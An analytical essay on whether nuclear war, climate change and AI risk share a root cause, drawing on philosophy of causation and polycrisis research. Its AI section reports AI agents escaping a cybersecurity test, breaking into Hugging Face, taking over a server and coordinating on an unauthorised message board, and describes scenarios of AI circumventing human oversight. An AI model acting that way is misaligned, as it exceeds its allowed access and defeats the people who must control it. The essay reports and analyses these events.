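# Do nuclear war, climate change and AI risk share one root cause?

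## The three risks and the questions asked about them

Researchers study nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as possible causes of a global catastrophe. Some writers trace all three to a single source, while others think they have little in common beyond their scale. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know how each catastrophe would happen and which of several questions a given writer is answering.

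### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable harm worldwide. Researchers disagree on how large that share must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, uses a threshold of 10% of the world's population, while Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a far lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The 1918 influenza, which killed 1–5% of the world's people, meets only the lower threshold.

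Existential risk is a narrower term for the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, would probably qualify, though some scholars think a few human populations would survive it. The part about future prospects is contentious. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) objects to a similar definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, arguing that what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values.

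A hazard is the thing that does the harm, such as a drought. A vulnerability is a feature of a society that makes a hazard more harmful. Kemp writes that the Maya city-state of Caracol, for example, came through one drought with few signs of breakdown. A later drought was about as severe, but by then warfare and inequality had divided the city, and it fell into a rapid and lasting crisis.

A risk factor is a condition that makes one or more catastrophes more likely or more harmful without being a catastrophe itself. For example, distrust between nuclear-armed governments is a risk factor because it makes leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. The term overlaps with "vulnerability" but is broader, because it also covers conditions that make a hazard more likely to arise.

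### Nuclear war

A government might start a nuclear war on purpose, because it believes it can destroy the enemy's weapons or will lose unless it uses its own. Governments try to prevent this through deterrence, with each side keeping enough weapons to answer a first strike with a catastrophic one. A government might also launch by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Or a conventional war might escalate as each side responds to the other, until one uses a nuclear weapon. These routes can combine, since a false alarm is more convincing during a crisis. Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the danger has grown since 2017, citing, among other things, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the recurrent border crises between India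 and Pakistan.

Nuclear arsenals are still large, though they have shrunk from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deployable warheads at about 9,615 in June 2025.

Most of the deaths from a nuclear war would probably come later and far from the explosions. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, describes how this would happen. Heat from the detonations sets cities alight, and the blast starts more fires in the rubble. Where there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into firestorms that drive smoke upward. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out with the rain, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the weather, where sunlight warms it so it rises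 further. The surface below turns cold, dark and dry, which scientists call nuclear winter, and crops fail even in countries where no bomb fell.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 2022 estimate by a team of climate and crop modellers that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In 2026 Xu and colleagues still cite the team's full range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people short of food. The low figure is for an India–Pakistan war with 100 small weapons and 5 million tonnes of soot, and the high figure is for a war with 4,400 weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot. In every scenario, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. All but the smallest war would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

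Much of the toll depends on what people do afterwards. The modellers assume that international food trade stops, and in their worst India–Pakistan case, with 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people go without food. But if survivors shared food evenly across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops that now feed livestock, there would be enough for everyone in the same models. The size of the war is also open to question. The largest baseline scenario in the National Academies study has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 assumed in the highest estimate.

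Scientists also disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, though Ross writes that they largely agree a great deal of it there would cool the whole planet. Researchers at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects institutional interests, and he may be right, but that doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. The National Academies committee did not pick a side, and a United Nations panel should report in 2027. For now, 5 billion is a fair estimate of how many people a very large war could kill if the soot rises and trade stops, but it is not a forecast for nuclear war in general. Even in such a war, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks direct extinction is unlikely.

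### Climate change

Climate change does harm without anyone launching a weapon. People burn fossil fuels, clear forests and raise livestock, and the resulting greenhouse gases build up and trap heat. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) puts the global mean temperature for 2024 at 1.55°C above the average for 1850–1900.

Future warming depends partly on emissions and partly on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives a likely range of 2.5–4°C. The worst outcomes lie above that range, where probabilities are low but the harm would be very great. Kemp puts the chance that a doubling would bring 4.5°C or more at 18%. That looks high, because if the probability outside the IPCC's range is split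 evenly between the two ends, the chance of anything above 4°C is about one in six. Even a few per cent would still be a high chance of warming that severe.

Warming can also reinforce itself. Past a tipping point, a change in one part of the climate system continues on its own, as when an ice sheet begins an irreversible collapse. Of the 16 such parts in an assessment that Kemp cites, six are highly likely to tip at 1.5–2°C of warming. In a more speculative model, layers of low cloud break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's concentration, which adds another 8°C. However, cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenario increasingly unlikely.

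The path from heat to mass death is harder to trace. Harvests could fail, people could leave, and governments that were already weak could lose control or fight over what remains. Kemp complains that academic papers that call 5 or 6°C of warming catastrophic never explain how it would cause mass death. Studies suggest that climate change can worsen conflict where governance is weak and societies are ethnically divided, but nobody knows how this relationship would change at much higher temperatures. Judging by Caracol, much would depend on the condition of the societies affected.

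ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. In an earlier paper, Kemp and his co-authors called the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Both views could be right, since a small risk can also be neglected.

### Artificial intelligence

People could misuse AI. A government might use it to wage more destructive wars, or a small group might use it to design a pathogen they could not have designed without it. In both cases, people intend the harm and AI makes it easier to carry out.

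Humans could also lose control of an AI system. Suppose developers build a system that plans better than people do and whose goals differ somewhat from theirs. Human oversight then becomes an obstacle to those goals, and a capable enough system might find ways around it. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survive. Many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

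Humans might also lose influence gradually, even if every AI system follows instructions. Firms and governments would hand decisions to AI one at a time because it is cheaper or faster, and each step would make sense to whoever took it. Eventually a government would no longer need its citizens' work, taxes or military service, so it would have less reason to listen to them. People might remain formally in charge but be unable to take the decisions back. This is a conjecture about incentives, which is harder to test than a claim about how one system behaves.

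As of late 2026, AI companies run their models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, write and execute code, and message one another. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR found about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other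 third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, and says that an unreleased research model was the main driver. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Whether this counts as losing control is disputed. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at the task it was given. That is a fair correction to the headlines, but it is not very reassuring, because the loss-of-control argument predicts that an AI will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. The incident is weaker evidence for the later steps of that argument, in which people cannot regain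 control at all.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control, which are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled. The explanations so far for outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November are a network-capacity issue, a software bug and a router installation, though the homeland security secretary had passed on a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible.

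### Four questions

The three catastrophes plainly differ in their nearer causes. A few people could start a nuclear war in minutes, whereas billions of people warm the planet over decades. That does not rule out a deeper cause behind them all, and it does not establish one. Much of the debate is confused because writers slide between four questions:

1. Do the risks have the same origin?
2. Do they affect one another, so that one makes another likelier or worse?
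3. Would one remedy reduce them all?
4. Should one team, or one method, study them all?

Smoking shows how the answers can differ. It causes both lung cancer and house fires, so many victims share the same origin of harm, but lung cancer does not cause house fires. Someone who quits after forty years ends the fire risk that evening but keeps some of the extra cancer risk for years, so removing the shared cause works unevenly. The two harms also require different expertise, since firefighters do not diagnose cancer.

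Covering risks together does not show that they share a cause either. The Global Challenges Foundation covers climate change, nuclear weapons, military AI and asteroids in one report, though asteroids clearly have a different origin from the other three. According to the report's foreword, the man-made risks are so interconnected that governments cannot address them in "isolated silos". This argument from interaction to response may be sound, but it needs the further premise that separate efforts would miss a large part of the danger, and it does not establish whether the risks share an origin.

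Three positions recur in the debate. The one-cause thesis is that nuclear war, climate change and AI risk have the same root cause, such as the pursuit of power by small groups or a competition that no one can leave. In separate-hazard analysis, analysts estimate and manage each risk by its own causes, probability and remedies. The interaction view, which many writers on "polycrisis" share, is that the risks are causally linked but need not have a single origin.

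## What it would mean for several risks to have one root cause

People use the word "cause" loosely. They may blame the same war on a border incident, a dictator or capitalism, and each answer may be partly right. The one-cause thesis needs a stricter meaning. The root cause must help produce each risk, because the thesis is false if the supposed cause is merely present when each risk arises. It must also be more specific than something like the existence of people, which would make the thesis true but useless.

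### Causes as parts of a larger condition

Suppose investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out that the short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove could have burned the same house, and the short circuit would not have burned it if there had been no flammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. The investigators mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit.

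Mackie's name for such a cause is an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is whatever else completes the set, and Y is every other way the fire could start.

Nuclear war could start under more than one set of conditions. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would start a war only if weapons were ready to launch, a crisis made the alarm believable, and officials believed it. A deliberate first strike needs a different set of conditions. So someone who says that distrust causes nuclear war may mean only that distrust belongs to one of these sets, in which case war could still start without it.

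Mackie also notes that we can know A is a cause without being able to list X and Y. Supporters of the one-cause thesis therefore don't have to describe every route to catastrophe, but they do need some reason to think that their factor completes a set for each of the three risks.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on what we are comparing, which Mackie calls the causal field, because a factor present throughout a comparison cannot explain a difference within it. A dose of radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other men exposed to the same radiation do not.

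### Common causes

A common cause is one that contributes to several outcomes. The best-known account is in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's posthumous 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) retells his story of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady fall ill on the same night more often than they would by chance. They don't infect each other, but they eat at the same restaurants, which sometimes serve tainted food.

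Suppose the food is tainted 10% of the time, and each actor has an 80% chance of getting ill after eating tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill 2.9% of the time, but they are actually both ill 7.3% of the time.

Reichenbach's principle is that when two events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions:

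- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations express what Reichenbach called screening off. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change the probability that the leading lady is ill. The two inequalities mean that tainted food makes each illness more likely.

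An observed correlation between global catastrophes would not settle whether they share one root cause. When both actors are ill, there is still about a 12% chance that the food was fine and they fell ill for separate reasons. If two events are no longer correlated once a third factor is held fixed, that factor may be their common cause or the middle link in a causal chain from one to the other. Statistics of this kind therefore cannot show whether the risks share one cause or affect one another.

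None of the three catastrophes has happened, so nobody has a record of how often they occur together. Parallel trends would not show a common cause either, because any two things that drift upward will look related. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, as the philosopher Elliott Sober observed, and there is no reason to think they share a cause. Nuclear weapons and climate change do not even follow parallel trends, since nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the 1980s while the planet has warmed.

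Resemblance is also weak evidence of a common cause. Latin and Armenian descend from a common language, and one sign of this is that "du" in Latin regularly corresponds to "erk" in Armenian, as in *duo* and *erku*, their words for "two", even though the sounds are nothing alike. So even a close resemblance between a race among AI companies and a nuclear arms race is little evidence that the two have the same origin. Anyone who claims a common cause has to show how it produces each risk.

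Two outcomes can have more than one common cause. If the actors also shared a draughty dressing room, their illnesses would still be correlated on nights when the food was fine. So finding one common cause of the three risks would not show that it was the only one, or the most important.

### Changing the cause

The philosopher James Woodward and others argue that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. For example, a storm often follows a fall in the barometer because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, so the barometer's fall does not cause the storm.

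The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X) to mean that someone sets X rather than observes it. For a barometer, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that Woodward and his colleague Christopher Hitchcock proposed for an intervention on X. The intervention must replace whatever normally determines X. It must affect Y only through X, and nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by another route. The other causes of Y must stay the same. Giving patients a useless drug can fail these conditions and still seem to work, because the experience of receiving treatment helps them recover.

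Political reforms rarely change only one thing. A treaty might build trust between two nuclear-armed governments and also allow inspections of their missile sites. If the danger of war then fell, we could not tell whether the trust or the inspections had reduced it. A world government that ended competition between states would raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

Something can be a cause even if no one can intervene on it. We can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides, although no one can change it, because Newton's theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different. Claims about the causes of global catastrophe must also rest on theory, since no one can run experiments on civilisation. But no theory of society is nearly as reliable as Newton's theory of gravity, so claims about what would happen without some deep social cause will stay uncertain.

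### Four tests for a root cause

A root cause is a common cause that lies behind the nearer causes and whose removal would greatly reduce all the outcomes. Mackie comes close to this idea with a case in which Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. Smith and Jones caused the crime, yet Mackie allows that the existence of the organisation may be a "deeper cause".

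A candidate root cause of nuclear war, climate change and AI risk should pass four tests:

1. **It is present in all three cases.** It should be part of the main routes to each catastrophe, and not just exist at the same time.
2. **Changing it would change all three risks.** The change should be large, though there is no exact threshold.
3. **It is specific.** It should exclude trivial answers such as "humans exist" or "technology exists".
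4. **It explains more than the nearer causes already do.**

A root cause has to be specific to the outcomes it explains. Otherwise "humans exist" would qualify, because humans are involved in all three risks and removing them would end all three. The existence of humans is only a precondition, which means that the catastrophes can't happen without it but it is equally present when they don't happen. Oxygen is a precondition of house fires in the same way, and investigators don't name it as the cause of one. Technology is also a precondition of all three risks, but it gives us solar panels too, which reduce climate risk. A shared precondition is weaker than a root cause because it doesn't explain why the catastrophes are more likely at some times than others or show what to change.

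Whether a factor counts as a precondition or a cause depends on which situations we compare. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the background, so long as we don't do both at once. For this debate, the sensible comparison is between different ways human societies could live and govern themselves, because people can choose between them.

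The requirement that a root cause explain something further is harder to state correctly. In standard causal models, once we know all the direct causes of an event, knowing its more distant causes does not improve our prediction. If we knew exactly which missiles were ready, which alarms had sounded and what each leader believed, learning that the states were rivals would not change our estimate of the chance of war. If a root cause had to improve predictions even when we knew all the direct causes, nothing would count as a root cause, including the criminal organisation.

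That would be the wrong standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* describes a theory in which a factor is not a cause if something earlier or simultaneous makes it irrelevant to the effect, but a later link in the chain does not disqualify it. A root cause should explain why the nearer causes keep appearing, or why new ones replace them when someone removes them. If governments ban one weapon and soon build another that is just as dangerous, the weapons probably have a deeper cause that we should look for.

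### Human nature as a candidate

Human nature is an obvious first candidate for a shared root cause. In an undergraduate paper, *The Existential Threat of Climate Change, Nuclear War and Artificial Intelligence*, Lenka (2025) calls the human factor the common link between the three. Lenka traces climate change to short-term thinking and the pursuit of economic gain, nuclear war to fear and mistrust between nations, and the danger from AI to countries racing to outpace one another.

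Human decisions play a part in all three risks. But greed, fear and rivalry are different traits, and calling them all "human nature" doesn't show that they work in the same way. Someone could link the three risks just as well by blaming them all on "bad decisions".

It is also unclear what changing human nature would mean. Some statisticians hold that belonging to a species is not a proper cause, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard. A cause can be beyond our power to change, as the moon's gravity is, but we need to understand what changing it would mean. We could be less strict and simply imagine humans with a different nature, but the answer would then depend on which nature we imagined. More patient humans, for example, might burn less coal but fear their neighbours just as much.

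A supporter could reply by choosing one trait, such as short-sightedness, the habit of giving too little weight to future harm. Far-sighted people would probably cut their emissions a good deal. They might also be more careful with AI, though a far-sighted developer could still hurry if she expected a less careful rival to get there first. But far-sightedness would not much help an officer who has a few minutes to judge a false alarm. Aggression matters for war, but the emissions from driving to work don't come from aggression. Human nature seems to cover all three risks only if the supporter doesn't specify which trait is meant.

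The most famous objection is that human nature does not vary enough to explain why war breaks out at some times and not others. Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1959 that if human nature was in some sense the cause of war in 1914, it was equally the cause of peace in 1910. Something else must have changed in those four years. The same objection applies to nuclear weapons, because human nature includes Petrov's good judgement as much as anyone's fear, and humans built the arsenals of the 1980s and later got rid of most of them.

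Pechlivanis is not fully persuaded by Waltz, and argues that the search for a fundamental cause of war should begin with people, because there can be war without states but not without people. People are indispensable to war, but that only makes them a precondition. A better reply to Waltz is that constant things can be causes. Gravity barely changes from day to day, but it still makes dropped cups fall. Human nature might well explain why we face these risks and an imaginary species of patient cooperators would not. It could even give us a reason to expect any institution we build to fail sometimes. But it would not help us choose between institutions, because the same humans would have to run all of them.

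Human nature also explains little that more immediate causes don't already explain. It doesn't account for why emissions rose when they did, or why nuclear arsenals grew and then shrank. I would not rule out particular traits as risk factors for one or two of the catastrophes, but human nature as a whole is a shared precondition, not a root cause.

Waltz's objection applies to other proposed root causes too. His own explanation of war relied on anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, and Pechlivanis notes that anarchy was also the same in 1910 and 1914. Anyone who blames competition needs to show that it varies and that the danger varies with it.

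### Why one cause may need several remedies

Even if a candidate passed all four tests, one remedy might not be enough. Like the smoker who quits late, a society that removed a root cause tomorrow would still face some of the danger, because it would still have thousands of nuclear warheads, the carbon dioxide already in the air, and the AI models already built.

On Mackie's account, a cause produces an outcome only together with other conditions, so we can often prevent the outcome by removing one of those conditions instead. A sprinkler stops the fire even if nobody repairs the wiring. Even if the three risks share one cause, their other conditions differ. Governments could require a second, independent confirmation before acting on a missile warning, but this would do nothing for the climate. Cheaper clean energy reduces emissions but does not keep an AI agent inside its test environment.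 These measures may also be much quicker than removing the root cause.

Risks with different origins can also share a remedy. Food stores would help after an asteroid strike as well as after a nuclear war. But if a root cause keeps producing new immediate causes, people who deal only with the immediate ones will have to start again each time, and that is a good reason to look for the root cause.

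### A worked example

To see how a common cause affects the overall danger, suppose three hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The numbers are invented.

If the hazards are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%. The chance of at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

We can now add a shared driver that has a 50% chance of being present. Each hazard has a 15% chance of occurring if the driver is present and a 5% chance if it is absent. The overall chance of each hazard is still 10%, the average of the two. Once we know whether the driver is present, the hazards are independent, as in Reichenbach's equations.

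| | Independent hazards | Driver present | Driver absent | Shared driver overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 27.1% | 38.6% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Average number | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The driver makes it more likely that several catastrophes happen in the same century, but slightly less likely that any happens at all. Each of the three hazards still has a 10% chance per century, so over 1,000 possible centuries there are about 300 catastrophes with or without the driver. If the hazards are independent, those catastrophes fall in 271 of the centuries, and 28 centuries have two or more. With the driver, they fall in only 264 centuries, and 34 have two or more.

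A stronger driver has a larger effect. Suppose each hazard has a 20% chance of occurring when the driver is present and cannot occur without it. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 24.4%, and the chance of at least two rises to 5.2%.

This comparison does not show that a common cause makes the world safer, because it holds each hazard at 10%. If we had put each hazard at 5% because we had overlooked the driver, discovering it and revising each to 10% would raise our estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe from 14.3% to 26.4%. A driver already included in our estimates mostly affects how likely the catastrophes are to happen together, which matters a great deal if humanity could recover from one but not from two.

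The model also shows how a common cause can look like interaction. If one hazard strikes, the chance that the driver is present rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of each other hazard rises from 10% to 12.5%, even though no hazard in the model affects any other. If hazards did affect each other, as when a war disrupts the food trade that people need after a failed harvest, the equations would no longer hold, and knowing about the driver would not be enough to predict how often catastrophes happen together.

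## What polycrisis means and what it does not claim

Writers who hold the interaction view often use the word "polycrisis" for several crises that happen together and make one another worse. Their definitions differ somewhat, and some come closer to the one-cause thesis than others.

### Where the word came from

The French theorist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. They thought the most vital problem of the day was the "complex intersolidarity" of problems, conflicts and crises, rather than any single threat. Their list of what this included ended with "the general crisis of the planet", so they were already hinting at something larger behind the separate problems.

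The sustainability scholar Mark Swilling later used the word for global economic and political crises that multiply one another's effects. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, borrowed it from Morin in 2016 and applied it to Europe. The Irish Times' *Global threats have evolved from crisis to polycrisis* (2022) lists the troubles he was connecting: the euro crisis in Greece, the war in Syria, the movement of refugees, and Brexit.

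In October 2022 the economic historian Adam Tooze brought the word "polycrisis" to a much wider public in the Financial Times. Three months later the World Economic Forum, which hosts business and political leaders at Davos each January, used it in its annual report on global risks. Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* quotes the report's warning of "the risk of polycrises". The Forum thus treated a polycrisis as something that might happen, while Tooze thought one was already under way. Henig (2023), in *Polycrisis*, calls the word the buzzword of the 2023 Davos meeting. It soon went out of fashion, and Imperfect Notes' *Polycrisis redux deluxe* observes that it was missing from the Davos programme in 2024 and 2025.

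### Tooze's doubt about a single cause

Tooze (2022) writes in *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* that in the 1970s people of very different politics could still blame their worries on a single cause, whether late capitalism, too much or too little economic growth, or an excess of entitlement. Having one cause also let them imagine one sweeping solution, such as a social revolution or free markets. Tooze finds recent crises disorientating because he thinks it is no longer plausible to point to "a single cause and, by implication, a single fix".

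He supports this mainly by listing shocks such as a pandemic, droughts, floods, wildfires, a panic in the British bond market, and the threat of a third world war. The list shows that the shocks are of different kinds, but different kinds of harm can have the same cause. Smoking, for example, causes both lung cancer and house fires. People in the 1970s may also have been wrong, as Quartz argues in saying that a single cause was never plausible. In that case our confidence has changed since the 1970s, but the way the world's problems arise may not have.

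Tooze also moves too quickly from cause to fix, since even a single root cause may call for several remedies.

In a companion essay, *Polycrisis*, Tooze answers the most obvious objection, that economic development drives everything on his list and so there is really one big crisis. He argues that this overlooks how diverse the crises are, and that nobody understands development well enough to use it as an explanation. To Marxists who would name capitalism instead, he points out that China, under its Communist Party, has recently done more than any other country to change the planet.

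His point about how little we understand development is the better one, because "development" covers so much that it could explain almost anything. But Tooze conceded in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2023) that the success of economic growth was itself producing dramatic risks, to the environment and from new diseases. That makes growth a partial common cause of several crises.

Polycrisis does not mean that growth is the root cause of nuclear war, climate change and AI risk. Growth explains much of the rise in emissions, and it helps pay for the computing that AI needs. But since the 1980s the world economy has grown enormously, while the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80%, to 12,705 in 2022 (Tooze's figure). If growth drives the danger of nuclear war, other factors must be able to outweigh it.

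### A definition for researchers

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has tried to turn "polycrisis" into a technical term. Its first definition, in April 2022, described a global polycrisis as three or more interacting systemic risks that could bring about a runaway and irreversible failure of natural and social systems. In January 2024, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and four colleagues published a new definition in a peer-reviewed paper (summarised in Cascade Institute, 2024). *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), a guide to the same work, defines a global polycrisis as crises in several of the world's systems that have become "causally entangled" and seriously damage humanity's prospects.

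A crisis, in this sense, is already happening and does significant harm to a large number of people in a fairly short time. The global systems are the large arrangements that human life depends on, such as food, energy, health, the economy and the climate. The crises must be "causally entangled", so an earthquake and an unrelated banking collapse in the same month would not be a polycrisis.

The crises must also do different, and usually greater, harm together than they would separately. Suppose a drought alone would leave 2 million people in a country short of food, because imports would replace most of the lost harvest. A blockade alone would leave 1 million short, because the harvest would be good. If both happen at once, neither source of food can make up for the loss of the other, and perhaps 8 million people go short. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding up separate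 estimates can badly understate the harm.

Lawrence and his co-authors deliberately don't specify how much harm a crisis must cause to count as a polycrisis. They think the world is already in a polycrisis, and that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 were earlier ones.

### Stresses and triggers

Lawrence and colleagues divide the causes of a crisis into slow stresses and fast triggers. A stress, such as rising inequality or a warming climate, weakens a system over years or decades. A trigger, such as an assassination or a large bankruptcy, takes seconds to weeks. A crisis begins when a trigger acts on a system that stresses have already weakened.

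Researchers often picture a system as a ball in a bowl. Small knocks push the ball up the side and it rolls back. A stress makes the bowl shallower, until even a small knock sends the ball over the rim. The crisis lasts until the ball settles, either back in the old bowl or in a new one.

In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Stresses had built up over the previous years as banks bought securities that few people understood and came to depend on one another's solvency. The crisis required both the stresses and the trigger. This fits Mackie's account of causes, because neither was enough alone, but both belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough.

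Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) argue in *Global Systemic Stresses* that people pay too much attention to triggers. Drier forests made the fires so destructive in 2023, Canada's worst recorded wildfire season, but several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires, which occur every year. They write that if stresses keep getting worse, a trigger will "almost inevitably" come along.

This resembles the case of Smith and Jones, whose criminal organisation would have replaced them if they had not committed the crime. A stress is a deeper cause in the same sense, because it explains why preventing one trigger may not prevent the crisis. However, "almost inevitably" is too strong for nuclear war. The false alarm of September 1983 did not lead to war, even though it came at a tense time in the Cold War, when there were tens of thousands of warheads. Triggers for a nuclear war may be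 rare enough, and the people who handle them careful enough, for a dangerous period to pass without war.

### How crises spread

The 2024 paper describes three pathways by which crises in different systems become entangled:

- **Common stresses.** One slow process weakens several systems. An ageing population raises the cost of health care and also shrinks the workforce that pays for it.
- **Domino effects.** A crisis in one system sets off or worsens a crisis in another.
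- **Feedback between systems.** Two crises keep making each other worse. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic deadlier.

Lawrence and his co-authors apply these to the Covid-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Warming is a common stress. It strains farming and disrupts habitats, which brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals and makes new diseases more likely to reach humans. This does not show that warming caused Covid-19.

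The pandemic's effects spread from health to the economy. Governments closed businesses, and Tooze estimates that world output fell by 15–20% within weeks. Governments then spent heavily to support people who could not work, which contributed to inflation. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war and the sanctions that followed disrupted energy and food supplies. Prices rose further. Poor families had to spend more of their income on food and had less left for education or starting a business, which deepened the poverty that had made them vulnerable.

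The feedback in the example is more speculative. Economic hardship may help nationalist leaders win power, and such leaders tend to withdraw from international cooperation. With less cooperation, countries cut emissions more slowly, extreme weather gets worse, and more people migrate. Hostility to migrants then wins the nationalists more support. Each of these six links is believable, but if each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole loop would have only about a 12% chance. The full loop is therefore less likely than its plausible steps suggest, although part of it could still do harm.

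In this example, the pandemic, the warming and the invasion had largely separate origins and became linked through their effects, especially on food prices. The example doesn't require the pandemic or the warming to have caused the invasion, and tracing all three to one source would require a separate argument. Of the pathways, only common stresses involve a common cause.

### Systemic risk, existential risk and metacrisis

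A systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down because a disturbance spreads through its connections, as bank failures can spread through the financial system. Lawrence and colleagues give three main differences between systemic risk and polycrisis. Work on systemic risk is about harm that could happen, while work on polycrisis is about harm that is happening. Analysts of systemic risk usually study one or two systems, whereas a polycrisis always involves several. These analysts also emphasize the complexity of the risks, while polycrisis researchers emphasize the complexity of the systems that produce them.

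Polycrisis and existential risk overlap only a little. A large enough asteroid could end humanity without being a polycrisis, because it would be a single event. The pandemic and the inflation that followed were part of a polycrisis under the 2024 definition, but they did not come close to ending humanity. A polycrisis could become bad enough to threaten human survival, but the definition does not imply that it will.

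The two ideas also differ over situations that are terrible but stable. In the picture of the ball and the bowl, a crisis is a time of instability, so these situations are not crises. Slavery, for example, caused immense suffering for centuries because it was so stable. Similarly, a world in which people had permanently lost control to AI systems might run smoothly for a very long time. It would be an existential catastrophe, but once it had settled, it would not be a crisis in this sense. People who worry most about such lasting outcomes will find the polycrisis definition too narrow.

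Metacrisis is the claim that many crises are symptoms of a deeper fault in how civilisation works. This is close to the thesis that they share one root cause. Someone can accept that crises are entangled while denying that a deeper fault underlies them all.

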